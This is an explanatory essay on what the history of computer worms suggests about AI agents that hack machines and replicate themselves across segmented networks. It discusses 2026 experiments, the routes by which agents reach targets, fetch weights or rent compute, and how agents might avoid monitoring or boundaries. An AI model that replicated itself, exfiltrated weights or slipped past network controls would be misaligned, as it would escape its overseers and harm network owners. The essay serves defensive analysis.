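# What the history of network worms says about autonomous AI replication across segmented networks

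## Worms, network boundaries and replicating AI

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself and starts a new copy on each. Worms have caused trouble on real networks since 1988, and network operators have relied heavily on barriers to contain them, such as filters at the edge, divisions inside the network and, for some sensitive equipment, no network connection at all. In 2026, the question of how well these barriers work began to apply to AI agents too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describe agents that broke into test machines and set up working copies of themselves there. Most of what is known about barriers and self-copying code still comes from worms.

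Security specialists distinguish worms from viruses, though people often use the words interchangeably. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, an account of the 1988 Morris worm, Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs on its own and "can propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines". A virus adds itself to another program and runs only when somebody runs that program. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, draw much the same distinction, but advise organisations not to spend much time sorting incidents by type because so much malicious software now mixes methods. For containment, the important difference is whether a person has to act. A virus generally has to wait for someone to open a file, while the fastest worms start themselves by attacking services that are always running (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues,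 2003, *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*).

The name "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a "tapeworm" program is loose in a computer network. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a harmless experiment that borrowed the idea at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). The local network there had over 100 computers, many of them idle at night. A piece of the worm on one machine sent another a query to see if it was free. The second machine restarted over the network and loaded the worm's program only if it accepted the request.

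Even so, Shoch and Hupp lost control of one of these worms. They left a small one running overnight and came back to dozens of crashed computers, some behind locked doors. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted in transit, so that each new host loaded it and crashed, and the worm kept searching for another. They ended the outbreak with a network message, prepared in advance, that ordered every copy to stop. They also found that cutting a network in two could make a worm grow. When someone disconnected the link between the machines in a two-machine worm, each machine registered the other as dead and recruited a replacement, leaving two worms.

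### What any spread requires

To spread, a program must be able to reach another machine, get into it, run there, and leave behind a copy that can do the same.

Reach means that a message from the infected machine arrives at the target. A worm also has to discover that the target exists. Weaver and colleagues describe several ways to do this, from trying random addresses to reading the infected machine's list of other machines it normally communicates with.

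A worm usually gets into a system by using an exploit, which is code or an action that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in the system. It can also get in without a flaw if it has a working credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access.

A program that gets into a new machine must also be able to run there. In 1988 the internet connected over 60,000 computers, by Spafford's count, but the Morris worm could infect only two families of them. The corrupted worm at PARC got into many machines but ran properly on none. The process must also repeat. If a program installs itself once and then stops, defenders can deal with it as an intrusion.

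The two standard defences, boundaries and patching, address different items in this list. A boundary is any barrier meant to limit which machines can reach each other. It does not fix flaws or protect machines on the same side as the infection. Patching installs a repaired version of the software, so a worm that reaches the machine can no longer use the flaw to get in. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, thought blocking was more promising during an outbreak, because engineers need days to write and test a repair, while a network can in principle block traffic automatically. After the Code Red worm of 2001, it took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most affected machines. Patching also does not stop a worm from logging in with a valid password. The Morris worm guessed passwords, and the prototype that Guan and colleagues built reused the ones it found.

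Meeting all four conditions once produces only one new copy. Whether an outbreak follows depends on how many other machines each infected machine infects, on average, before something stops it. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, call the point at which that average passes one the epidemic threshold. Outbreaks below the threshold die out, while those above it grow exponentially until vulnerable machines become scarce. Near the threshold, small changes in the average have large effects. Starting from a single infection, an average of 0.5 leads to about two infected machines in total and an average of 0.9 to about ten, while at 1.1 only the supply of vulnerable machines limits the total. The average depends partly on reaction time, the interval between the start of an outbreak and the point when containment takes effect.

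### Boundaries in one small company

A furniture maker might have thirty office laptops, a web server that takes orders from the public, a server that holds the accounts, and a computer that controls the workshop saws.

A perimeter firewall filters traffic between this network and the internet using a short set of rules. It allows outside connections only to the web server, so a worm on a distant machine that tries to connect to the office laptops gets no answer.

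Now suppose that one laptop is already infected. If the network is flat, meaning that every machine can reach every other, the firewall can't block the infection from spreading, because traffic from the laptop to the saws never passes through it. The infection can try all 32 other machines. A much larger flat network would not be much safer, since Weaver, Staniford and Paxson calculated that one machine trying only ten addresses a second gets through a block of 65,536 in under two hours. Security specialists use the term "lateral movement" for spread from one compromised machine to others inside the same organisation.

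Segmentation is the usual way to limit a worm's spread. A company might divide its network into office, server and workshop segments, with a filter at each crossing, so that an office laptop can open the accounts program but cannot reach the workshop's saws. A worm in the office segment can still spread to every laptop there. Micro-segmentation applies the same division to single machines or services, so that two laptops with no reason to communicate cannot connect. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends this on the assumption that intruders will get in and may already be inside. Micro-segmentation requires detailed, current knowledge of which machines need to communicate with each other. The software that enforces the rules on individual machines may also not run on old or industrial equipment, such as the saws.

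Alternatively, the company can create an air gap by unplugging the saw computer's network cable. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an arrangement in which the systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. Data would still reach the saws, because someone would bring new furniture designs over on a memory stick.

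All these boundaries can fail, and they do so in three main ways.

One is a connection nobody recorded. For example, the manufacturer of the saws may have fitted a modem years ago for remote servicing, and it appears on no diagram. Large organisations can have many such connections. According to CISA, accurately documenting what an attacker can reach is difficult in a complex network with only coarse divisions.

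Worms can also cross a boundary by misusing an allowed path. Every useful boundary lets some things through on purpose, such as customers' orders, software updates, or a supplier's connection to the accounts server. A worm that arrives this way breaks no firewall rule, and the company cannot close the path without losing the service it provides. Code Red attacked web servers, which a firewall has to leave open if the public is to use them. Weaver and colleagues noted in their taxonomy that early automatic-update programs did not check who had sent the update.

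The last route is by hand, when someone carries data across on a memory stick or on a laptop that was infected at home and brought back to the office.

By 2004, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson had listed small holes in firewalls, private links from other institutions and infected notebook computers among the ways worms had already entered organisations, many of which had solid firewalls. The three are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. For example, better network mapping can find a forgotten modem, but it won't secure a supplier's link that everyone knows about and needs.

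### When the program that copies itself is an AI agent

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and for capable models it requires a powerful graphics processor (GPU). Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no company can refuse a request or switch the model off.

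A model by itself only produces output, such as text. An AI agent combines a model with a program called a harness. The harness carries out the actions the model writes down, such as running a command, and feeds the results back so the model can choose the next step. A complete copy of an agent has three parts: the weights, the inference software, and the harness with its instructions. Autonomous replication means an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The copy is called a replica, and its generation is the number of copying steps between it and the original.

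Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, got open-weight Qwen models to do this. Given one instruction, an agent on a machine in Canada broke into a deliberately vulnerable server in the United States and installed all three parts there. The new copy then did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. Air and colleagues count a replica as successful once it answers requests, and use a stricter test of whether it launches a further attack. Only the stricter test corresponds to a worm, because it requires the copy to repeat the attack.

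Of the four conditions, the ability to run on the new machine changes most. The first piece of the Morris worm to arrive on a new host was 99 lines of code. The model in the Canada-to-India chain has 27 billion parameters, and the experimenters ran it on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

An agent can avoid that burden by replicating without copying its weights. Network boundaries affect replicas that carry the weights differently from those that don't.

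A self-contained replica carries its own weights. Air and colleagues observe that it depends on nothing outside once the transfer is complete. A network boundary can stop the weights from arriving or stop the replica from reaching other machines, but cutting off the machine does not shut the replica down. The weights can also come from somewhere other than the attacking machine. In a minority of successful runs, the agent had the target download them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Many firewalls would allow this traffic because it looks like an ordinary download from a permitted site.

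The other kind, a dependent replica, consists of the agent program alone and calls a model that runs elsewhere. It is small enough to run on an office laptop or a networked camera. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can close the account. No provider can do this to the worm that Guan and colleagues built, because machines too weak to run the model send their queries to a compromised machine with a GPU, which runs an open-weight model. Wherever the model runs, the replica can do little without it, so a network boundary that failed to keep the replica out can still disable it by blocking its calls.

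Models offered only as a service fit neither description neatly, because they have no access to their own weights. When Air and colleagues ran their test with Claude and GPT models, the agents installed Qwen on the target instead. This is not strictly self-replication, but the difference would matter little to the target's owner.

Such an outbreak could begin when a person releases the agent on purpose, or when an agent copies itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues measured only whether agents can replicate, not whether they would try. The distinction matters little for a network boundary, because the traffic it has to block may look the same in both cases.

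Neither experiment required the agent to cross much of a network boundary. Guan and colleagues divided their worm's task into finding a weakness, gaining administrator access and launching an independent replica, and they ran it on a flat network, which they call a worst case. Air and colleagues made each target directly reachable and gave it no layers of defence. The evidence on what happens when targets are hard to reach comes mainly from older outbreaks, and these seven together encountered every kind of boundary described above.

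| Worm | Year | Boundary it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | Hardly any; some sites disconnected themselves during the outbreak |
| Code Red | 2001 | Perimeter firewall |
| Slammer | 2003 | Perimeter firewall |
| Conficker | 2008 | Perimeter firewall and internal segmentation |
| Stuxnet | 2010 | Air gap |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Perimeter firewall and internal segmentation |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Internal segmentation |

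## Three views of what the worm record shows

Security researchers draw different conclusions from the history of worms. Some believe barriers contain self-copying code if an organisation builds them throughout its network. Others believe barriers mostly delay it. Since AI agents began to replicate in experiments, a few have argued that worms are a poor guide to them, either because agents are easier to catch or because they may not have to break in anywhere.

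Few of these people were answering exactly this question. The computer scientists who wrote in 2003 and 2004 were responding to outbreaks such as Code Red and Slammer. Most of the comments on AI agents are short remarks to journalists about the experiments of May and June 2026.

### Barriers built throughout the network

Weaver, Staniford and Paxson make the fullest case for containment. They assume that a worm will get in sooner or later, so they would divide an organisation's network into many small cells and put a device at the edge of each to watch the traffic leaving it. A worm can spread freely inside its own cell, which may be as small as one machine. Once the device detects the worm, it stops the infected machine from contacting anything outside the cell.

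Detection relies on how most worms of the period searched for victims. A worm that tries addresses roughly at random makes many connection attempts, most of which fail. An ordinary office laptop contacts fewer new machines and usually gets an answer. The device looks for this difference, so it needs no description of the particular worm and can stop one that nobody has seen before. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson's design could cut off a scanning machine after fewer than ten attempts.

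Those few attempts may still infect another machine, but the barrier can contain the outbreak if each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average. This limit is called the epidemic threshold. Suppose that every cell holds one machine and the device allows ten attempts. If one address in fifty belongs to a vulnerable machine, each infected machine infects 0.2 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If one address in five belongs to a vulnerable machine, the average is two and the outbreak grows. An organisation can stay below the threshold by making the devices more sensitive, having fewer vulnerable machines or creating more cells.

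The scheme has to cover the whole organisation, because a single infected machine outside it can attack everything else. It also has to run where the worm cannot interfere with it. By 2004 viruses commonly disabled antivirus software on the machines they infected, and Weaver, Staniford and Paxson expected worms to do the same to any worm protection installed there. They concluded that worm suppression had to be "built into the network fabric", ideally in the switches closest to the users' machines.

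The same reasoning made them doubt detectors at the perimeter. Early in an outbreak, a detector at the edge of an organisation's network may receive only one connection attempt from each infected machine on the internet, which isn't enough to distinguish a worm from a customer. A detector beside an infected machine can monitor nearly all of that machine's traffic, so the worm's pattern soon becomes obvious.

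In *Worms vs. perimeters* (2004), Weaver, Ellis and colleagues argued that worm writers have several ways around defences concentrated at a network's edge, so substantial defences have to go inside the local area network (LAN). They called a network protected in this way a "hard-LAN". Building one would require devices with about a hundred times better performance for their cost, and at least a hundred times better accuracy, than the intrusion detection systems of the time. Watching every part of the inside takes many more devices than the few needed at the edge, and each false alarm may cut off somebody who is trying to work.

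People who doubt that boundaries contain worms can therefore cite what *Worms vs. perimeters* says about the perimeter, and people who favour segmentation can cite its remedy.

Two decades later, Guan and colleagues recommend similar measures against AI agents in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They favour combining micro-segmentation with zero trust, in which systems check the identity and permissions behind every access request, including those from inside the organisation. An agent that had taken over an office laptop would then have to prove it was allowed to open the accounts server, even if the network let it connect.

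Weaver, Staniford and Paxson's warning about protection installed on the infected machine also applies to agents. Guan and colleagues' University of Toronto prototype tried to gain administrator access on each machine, which would usually let an intruder switch off a filter running there. A filter in the network switch, or on the uninfected machine at the other end of the connection, would still work.

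Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls by model vendors would do nothing to stop their worm, because it ran an open-weight model on stolen hardware. Network owners would have to stop it themselves, which is part of the case for relying on network measures.

### Barriers as a way to gain time

Moore and colleagues also favoured containment but were less hopeful. They expected software flaws to persist and repairs to arrive too late, so they considered blocking a worm's traffic "the most viable" defence. They simulated filters across the internet and found that the filters would have to react within minutes and cover nearly every path. They wrote that most realistic arrangements of filters could not contain some aggressive worms.

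A small gap in filtering matters so much because a worm copies itself. In one of Moore and colleagues' simulations, filters covered all but about 0.3% of the paths between networks, and a fast worm still spread widely through the rest. A lone intruder who tried one path at random would almost always find it blocked, but a worm tries from every machine it has infected, and each success gives it another machine to try from.

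A barrier that fails in this way can still be useful. During the Code Red outbreak, network operators blocked the worm's traffic by hand. Moore and colleagues report that this gave some parts of the internet limited protection but did not halt the worm. Slowing an outbreak also gives engineers time to write and install a patch. On this view, an organisation should count on a barrier to provide hours or days of delay and plan how to use that time.

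The other part of the argument is that real networks contain more paths than their owners know about. Besides the forgotten links and infected laptops already described, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson listed browser flaws and email attacks among the ways worms had entered organisations. A perimeter firewall normally lets staff browse the web and receive email. A network diagram may show both services accurately but give little idea of what can come in through them.

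AI agents could make these leftover paths more dangerous. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so many of the connections it finds lead to machines it cannot enter. An agent can examine each machine and choose an attack to suit it. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, made this argument about the Toronto prototype in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*: "Patch one hole, and it finds another." He was talking about patching, but the same concern applies when a company closes one route between two segments and overlooks another. An agent can also try again after a failure. In the Toronto experiment, new replicas returned to machines that had resisted earlier ones and tried different approaches.

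Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, went further in May 2026. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes his warning that "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" if it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Ladish said that this point was approaching rapidly. His remark doesn't mention firewalls or segmentation, but an AI that had spread so widely by breaking in would have got past many such barriers. The remark also points to a limit of local containment, since a company that removes every replica from its own network could be attacked again by a replica elsewhere.

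Palisade's researchers put more weight on the trend than on what agents could do at the time. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that agents' success rate on the whole replication task had risen sharply within about a year. If that continues, a barrier that stops one generation of models may fail against the next.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

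People who hold either position assume that the history of worms is informative about AI agents. Several security specialists who commented on the 2026 experiments thought the differences between the two were more important, above all the size of the program that has to move across the network.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the agent in Palisade's experiment copied a weight file of about 119 gigabytes to its target. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that this is unlike copying a small worm, and that the most powerful models needed too many resources to replicate themselves at all. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Landymore, asked readers to consider "how much noise it would make to send 100GB through an enterprise network" after each break-in. A skilled attacker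 tries to stay unnoticed, and a transfer of that size from a machine that normally sends a few documents would stand out to anyone monitoring the network.

An agent may be easy to notice even if it doesn't transfer model weights. Michael Agee, an adjunct professor of information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the Toronto prototype scanned the network, tried exploits repeatedly and sought higher privileges, and that "even a basic monitoring setup" could flag some of this. The prototype was also slower than Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. According to Guan and colleagues, the prototype needed hundreds of model calls per target and took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network.

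If these specialists are right, the worm record makes AI replication look harder to contain than it would be. Worms such as Code Red spread faster than defenders could respond because they were small and their next step took almost no time to compute. Defenders facing a larger, slower program could watch for it, investigate and disconnect machines by hand, and a network boundary would only have to delay it long enough for them to do so.

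Both sceptics still accept the comparison with worms as far as the method of attack is concerned. Watkins described the mechanism as "very familiar to anyone who has studied malware in depth", and Casanova-Mazet called the agent a worm with a planner attached. In the near term, they expected more trouble from criminals using agents to speed up ordinary intrusions than from an AI spreading on its own.

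A more worrying objection to the comparison is that a worm has to break into other people's computers, while an AI agent with money could rent one. The cloud provider would give the agent an address, a password and permission to run programs, as it does for any customer, and the agent could install a copy of itself without exploiting any vulnerability. Firewalls and segmentation inside other organisations would not stop this, because the agent would never try to enter their networks.

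RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), allows for this. It breaks autonomous replication into separate capabilities, including deploying a copy on a new system and obtaining "the money or compute needed". The main obstacles to an agent that rents its computers would be its ability to pay and the provider's willingness to keep it as a customer. The worm record offers little evidence about either. Its closest parallel is probably the harmless worm at Xerox PARC, which loaded itself only onto machines that accepted its request.

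Renting machines would not remove every boundary. RepliBench also covers whether a model can extract its own weights from a controlled environment. A model that a company keeps on its own servers would have to get its weights out before it could install them on a rented machine, and barriers around those servers could prevent that. An open-weight model would not face this obstacle because its weights are already public.

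The two objections to using worms as a guide have opposite implications. If replicating agents are resource-intensive and easy to detect, the history of worms exaggerates the danger. But if agents can rent what they need, that history draws attention to barriers they could avoid.

### The questions in dispute

Much depends on whether network boundaries are as complete in practice as on paper. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, who studied company networks, and Moore and colleagues, who studied the internet, agree that containment needs nearly complete coverage. Filtering most of the internet's paths would require extensive cooperation among internet providers, while a single company controls its own switches and can decide to protect all of them. The internet simulations may therefore be too pessimistic for a single company. But Weaver, Staniford and Paxson had little direct evidence that their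 approach worked inside one. They could not obtain recordings of internal traffic, so they tested their detector on traffic crossing the internet connection of an organisation with 6,000 machines. Outbreaks inside real organisations are a better test of internal containment.

It is also unclear how fast containment has to act. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a response that took minutes was too slow to contain the most aggressive worms. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson aimed to hold an infected machine to about one connection attempt a minute, which they thought would slow an outbreak enough for people to notice and intervene. The Toronto prototype spread more slowly than that even without a limit. Human defenders might be able to keep up if agents stay slow, but Guan and colleagues expect the available time to shrink as models and hardware become more efficient.

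People disagree too about what adaptation changes. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson designed their detector for worms that scan and excluded worms that find targets in other ways. An agent could use either approach. The prototype was easy to recognise partly because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide it, and they warn that an attacker could use a model's reasoning to avoid detection. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that organisations could still protect themselves with familiar measures such as prompt patching, strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Vazdar and Hutchins could both be right. Adaptation helps an agent find a usable path but does not create one where every path is closed, so its effect depends on how many paths defenders have left open.

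If each replica has to carry its own weights, the model's size matters and O'Reilly's objection is strong. The objection is much weaker against a dependent replica, which moves no weights but needs a connection that defenders may be able to find and block. How well a boundary works will depend partly on whether it has to detect a huge transfer or a stream of short messages.

Finally, current evaluations may not settle any of this. In the Toronto test network, every machine had at least one exploitable vulnerability, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or other software to detect an attack. Agee called the result "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment", and O'Reilly compared the environments in Palisade's test to soft jelly. Guan and colleagues accept that they did not measure whether their agent could find rare targets in a well-protected network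 or survive while defenders were looking for it. AISI noted that earlier evaluations had tested only some aspects of replication, such as copying weights between machines, and called for broader ones. In a September 2025 preprint described by Live Science, researchers argued that the ability to copy itself does not make an agent dangerous, and that its objectives, persistence and access to tools and networks matter far more. An agent could therefore pass a replication test and pose little danger outside the laboratory, or fail because it could not install a piece of software, a problem that someone releasing it on purpose might solve in advance.

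## Does a firewall at the edge keep worms out?

For most organisations, the first boundary a worm meets is the perimeter firewall. The first of four well-documented outbreaks between 1988 and 2017 happened when there were hardly any firewalls. In the other three, worms got into organisations that had them, by a different kind of path each time.

### Morris, 1988

Firewalls were not yet common when the Morris worm appeared. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the internet consisted of more than 500 separately run networks, and a user on any of them could reach any other. Each site handled its own security, often through a researcher who managed the computers part-time.

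The worm started at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November. By midnight, according to Spafford's chronology, it had infected machines at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, Dartmouth and the University of Utah. It got in through flaws in two common programs, one that handled email and one that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let people move between related machines without typing a password.

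A modern firewall would probably have stopped most of these attacks from outside the network. Attacks by email would have been harder to stop, because a mail server has to accept messages from strangers. The GAO noted that the worm's traffic was indistinguishable from legitimate traffic until it infected a computer.

No agency officially counted the infected machines, and the figure of 6,000 that many reporters used came from a guess. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe how two of their MIT colleagues told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps a tenth of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied that fraction to all 60,000. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

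Sites had no firewalls, so people separated networks by unplugging cables and switching off equipment. Eichin and Rochlis compared the sites' defences and judged full isolation "very effective in stopping the virus" and simple to carry out, though often inconvenient. The MIT Media Lab disconnected completely because the worm was using so much computing power that losing the network seemed the smaller problem.

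The largest disconnection came at 11:30 the next morning, when the Defense Communications Agency closed the gateways between Arpanet, a research network, and Milnet, an unclassified military one. The gateways stayed closed for almost a day. By then the worm had been spreading for more than eighteen hours, and it reached sites on Milnet anyway. It did not reach classified military systems, which had no physical connection to either network.

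Disconnection also delayed instructions for stopping the worm. A programmer at Berkeley sent out the first fix just before six on Thursday morning, about thirteen hours after the worm started. Most such instructions travelled by email or online bulletin boards, over the same network as the worm. Many sites had turned off their email in response to the outbreak, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake. The worm had other ways in, so machines at these sites could still catch it, but their managers no longer received instructions for removing it. Some of the computers that stopped handling mail also relayed messages for other sites, which delayed important warnings by as much as twenty hours.

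Spafford's chronology records how slowly some warnings spread. One he forwarded at 8:18 a.m. on Thursday reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. An anonymous message from Harvard, posted at 3:34 that morning with three steps for stopping the worm, took well over a day to spread. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and their programmers could exchange findings as they analyzed the worm.

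Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, but some were still offline three weeks later because their managers doubted that their systems were secure. Disconnecting early and completely protected a site but slowed the shared repair effort. This trade-off exists wherever repairs travel over the same connection as the infection. Spafford proposed setting up ways to share information outside the network before the next crisis.

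We can learn little about firewalls themselves from the Morris outbreak. *The internet worm*, another account of the attack, likewise argues that because it happened on an open network, one can infer little from it about closed networks that run critical operations.

### Code Red, 2001

On 19 July 2001 Code Red began trying random internet addresses in search of a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Moore and colleagues report that it infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, at a peak rate of about 2,000 a minute. They cite an estimate that recovering from this worm and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion.

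When Code Red spread in 2001, many organisations had firewalls, but the worm came in through connections they allowed so that the public could reach their web servers. A firewall that checks only a message's source and the service it is for cannot distinguish an attack on the web server from a customer's visit.

Network operators improvised three kinds of block during the Code Red outbreak. Some blocked all incoming web connections, which kept the worm out but also took the organisation's own website off the internet. Others used routers to discard messages containing text typical of the worm. This kept the website open, but it only worked once somebody had studied the worm and identified that text. A third group blocked outgoing web connections from infected machines, which protected other networks more than their own.

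According to Moore and colleagues, these blocks were the main protection that individual networks had, though they did not halt the worm. Blocking could work well for a company that did it in time, while the worm kept finding victims among the many networks that had done nothing. Code Red is therefore much stronger evidence that perimeter firewalls fail to end an outbreak than that they fail to protect their owners.

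Repair took far longer than the outbreak. Thousands of machines still had the flaw six weeks later.

A successor, Code Red II, preferred addresses close to the machine it had infected. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson cite it as their example of a worm that found small holes in firewalls by brute force. Once it was inside, its preference for nearby addresses led it to target the first infected server's neighbours, where the firewall had no control.

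### Slammer at a nuclear plant, 2003

Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. A single 376-byte message could infect a vulnerable machine, which then began sending the same message to random addresses. On 25 January 2003, Slammer infected computers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2003), reconstructed the route in a notice to plant operators. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear, had a firewall around its corporate network that blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. However, a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased line that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm and spread over this line into the corporate network. From there it reached the plant's network, because no firewall separated the two.

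The worm's messages flooded the site until its computers could no longer communicate with each other. At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which helps them monitor the plant. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. They lost the plant process computer 23 minutes later, and it was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Slammer existed only in memory, so staff could remove it by shutting down the server. They then installed Microsoft's patch and reconnected the server to the network.

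The plant's control and protection functions kept working, possibly because of an NRC rule, quoted by OODA Loop (2003), that safety-related systems must be isolated or able only to send data out. SecurityFocus' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003) reports that the display system also had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect, and that the plant had been offline since February 2002 because of a hole in the reactor head. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, US Representative Edward Markey (2003) warned that future worms would not "be polite enough to attack only defueled plants".

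The NRC concluded that the worm would not have infected the corporate network if the consultant's line had connected in front of the firewall. The firewall enforced the right rule, but the worm's traffic bypassed it. SecurityFocus reported that plant staff had believed the firewall protected their network.

In a February 2002 order, eleven months before the infection, the NRC had warned plants, including FirstEnergy's, about outside connections that bypassed their protection. FirstEnergy's information technology staff handled the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. The engineers also did not know about the SQL Server patch that Microsoft had released six months before the worm appeared. Installing it would have protected the servers even with the consultant's line in place.

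Afterwards the company began documenting all outside connections, put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks, and set up a process for reviewing and installing patches. Documenting the connections matters most for the perimeter, since nobody can filter a connection they don't know about.

### WannaCry and the National Health Service, 2017

WannaCry encrypted the files on each infected computer and demanded payment to unlock them. It appeared on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain. The report examined the effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The NHS in England consists of many separate organisations, including the trusts that run hospitals and local general practitioner (GP) practices.

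The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. It also found that managing their internet-facing firewalls would have guarded these organisations against infection, whether or not they had patched. This is the most favourable finding about perimeter firewalls in any of the four cases. Blocking Code Red's path completely also meant closing a public service, but the National Audit Office thought the NHS organisations could have made the necessary firewall changes.

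The finding is a judgement about what would have happened, and it concerns connections from the internet. A firewall facing the internet does not necessarily filter a link between two hospitals. NHS organisations share data and systems, and the auditors found that the Department of Health did not know how many organisations had lost access to records because they shared them with an infected trust.

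Hundreds of NHS organisations were warned to patch before WannaCry, but nobody had both the information and the authority to ensure that they did. Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* quotes the auditors' account of critical alerts in March and April 2017, in which NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told organisations to patch. The department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. The legal news service Out-Law reported that NHS Digital also could not compel a local organisation to act. The alerts still travelled further than the warning at Davis-Besse, which stopped between two groups inside one company.

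On the Friday evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry's own code, which stopped the worm from spreading. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes the switch as accidental and estimates that it halted the attack after seven hours and that the worldwide damage was about $1 billion.

NHS organisations cancelled almost 20,000 appointments and operations, and five accident and emergency departments had to divert patients. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), the NHS was lucky that the attack came on a Friday afternoon in summer and that the researcher found the kill switch fairly quickly. No network boundary ended this outbreak, and an organisation cannot count on the next worm having a kill switch.

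### How often firewalls fail

Cases like these make firewalls look worse than they are, because when a firewall blocks a worm, there is no incident to investigate. If a worm tried a thousand organisations with firewalls and got into ten, investigators might write up all ten. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that firewalls always fail, although 99% of them had held.

Records of a worm failing to get in are rare. Spafford describes one from 1988, when the Morris worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania. Logs there later showed 210 attempts over twelve hours, all of which failed because no machine was susceptible, rather than because a boundary kept the worm out. A firewall's successes would leave a similar log of failed attempts, which few people have any reason to publish.

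Some failures go unreported too. The infection at Davis-Besse became public in August 2003, about seven months after it happened, because the plant's operator had only recently acknowledged the disruption to the NRC, according to CBS News. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about an infection, especially a minor one. But a large outbreak is hard to hide, while a firewall that works produces nothing to report. The written record therefore probably overstates the failure rate, though nobody can calculate by how much from the failures alone.

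Estimating a rate requires a denominator, which here is the number of organisations or machines the worm could have affected, including those it did not. The four outbreaks differ greatly in this respect.

| Outbreak and group | Affected | Total | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris: computers on the internet | Under 5% | About 60,000 | Few firewalls existed |
| Code Red: vulnerable web servers | Almost 360,000 | Unknown | Servers that a firewall shielded are missing |
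| Slammer: US nuclear plants | 1 reported | 104 | The NRC's notice describes only one plant |
| WannaCry: NHS trusts in England | 80 | 236 | Some had disruption without infection |
| WannaCry: GP practices in England | 595 | 7,545 | Causes of escape unknown |

Moore and colleagues inferred the number of machines vulnerable to Code Red from the outbreak itself, so their estimate would not include vulnerable servers that a filter protected.

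The other 103 plants may have had firewalls that worked, no vulnerable servers, or infections that they did not report, so the Slammer figures don't support a success rate of 103 plants in 104. Markey asked the NRC which other plants had suffered infections or hacking attempts in the previous five years, and which ones it had studied. The NRC had told him of pilot studies at only four plants, which had found common weaknesses in how their networks were arranged.

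The NHS is the only case with a useful denominator for organisations, because investigators also counted the trusts that escaped. The National Audit Office counted at least 81 affected trusts out of 236. The table uses the slightly lower figure that Winder's *Special Report* gives from Smart (2018), *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*, an official review by the chief information officer for health and social care. By either count, WannaCry affected about a third of the trusts. It also affected about 8% of GP practices.

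WannaCry probably entered fewer than a third of trusts. The auditors' list covers trusts "infected or disrupted", so it includes some that were disrupted even though the worm may never have entered their networks. Officials had at first identified only 45 NHS organisations of any kind as infected.

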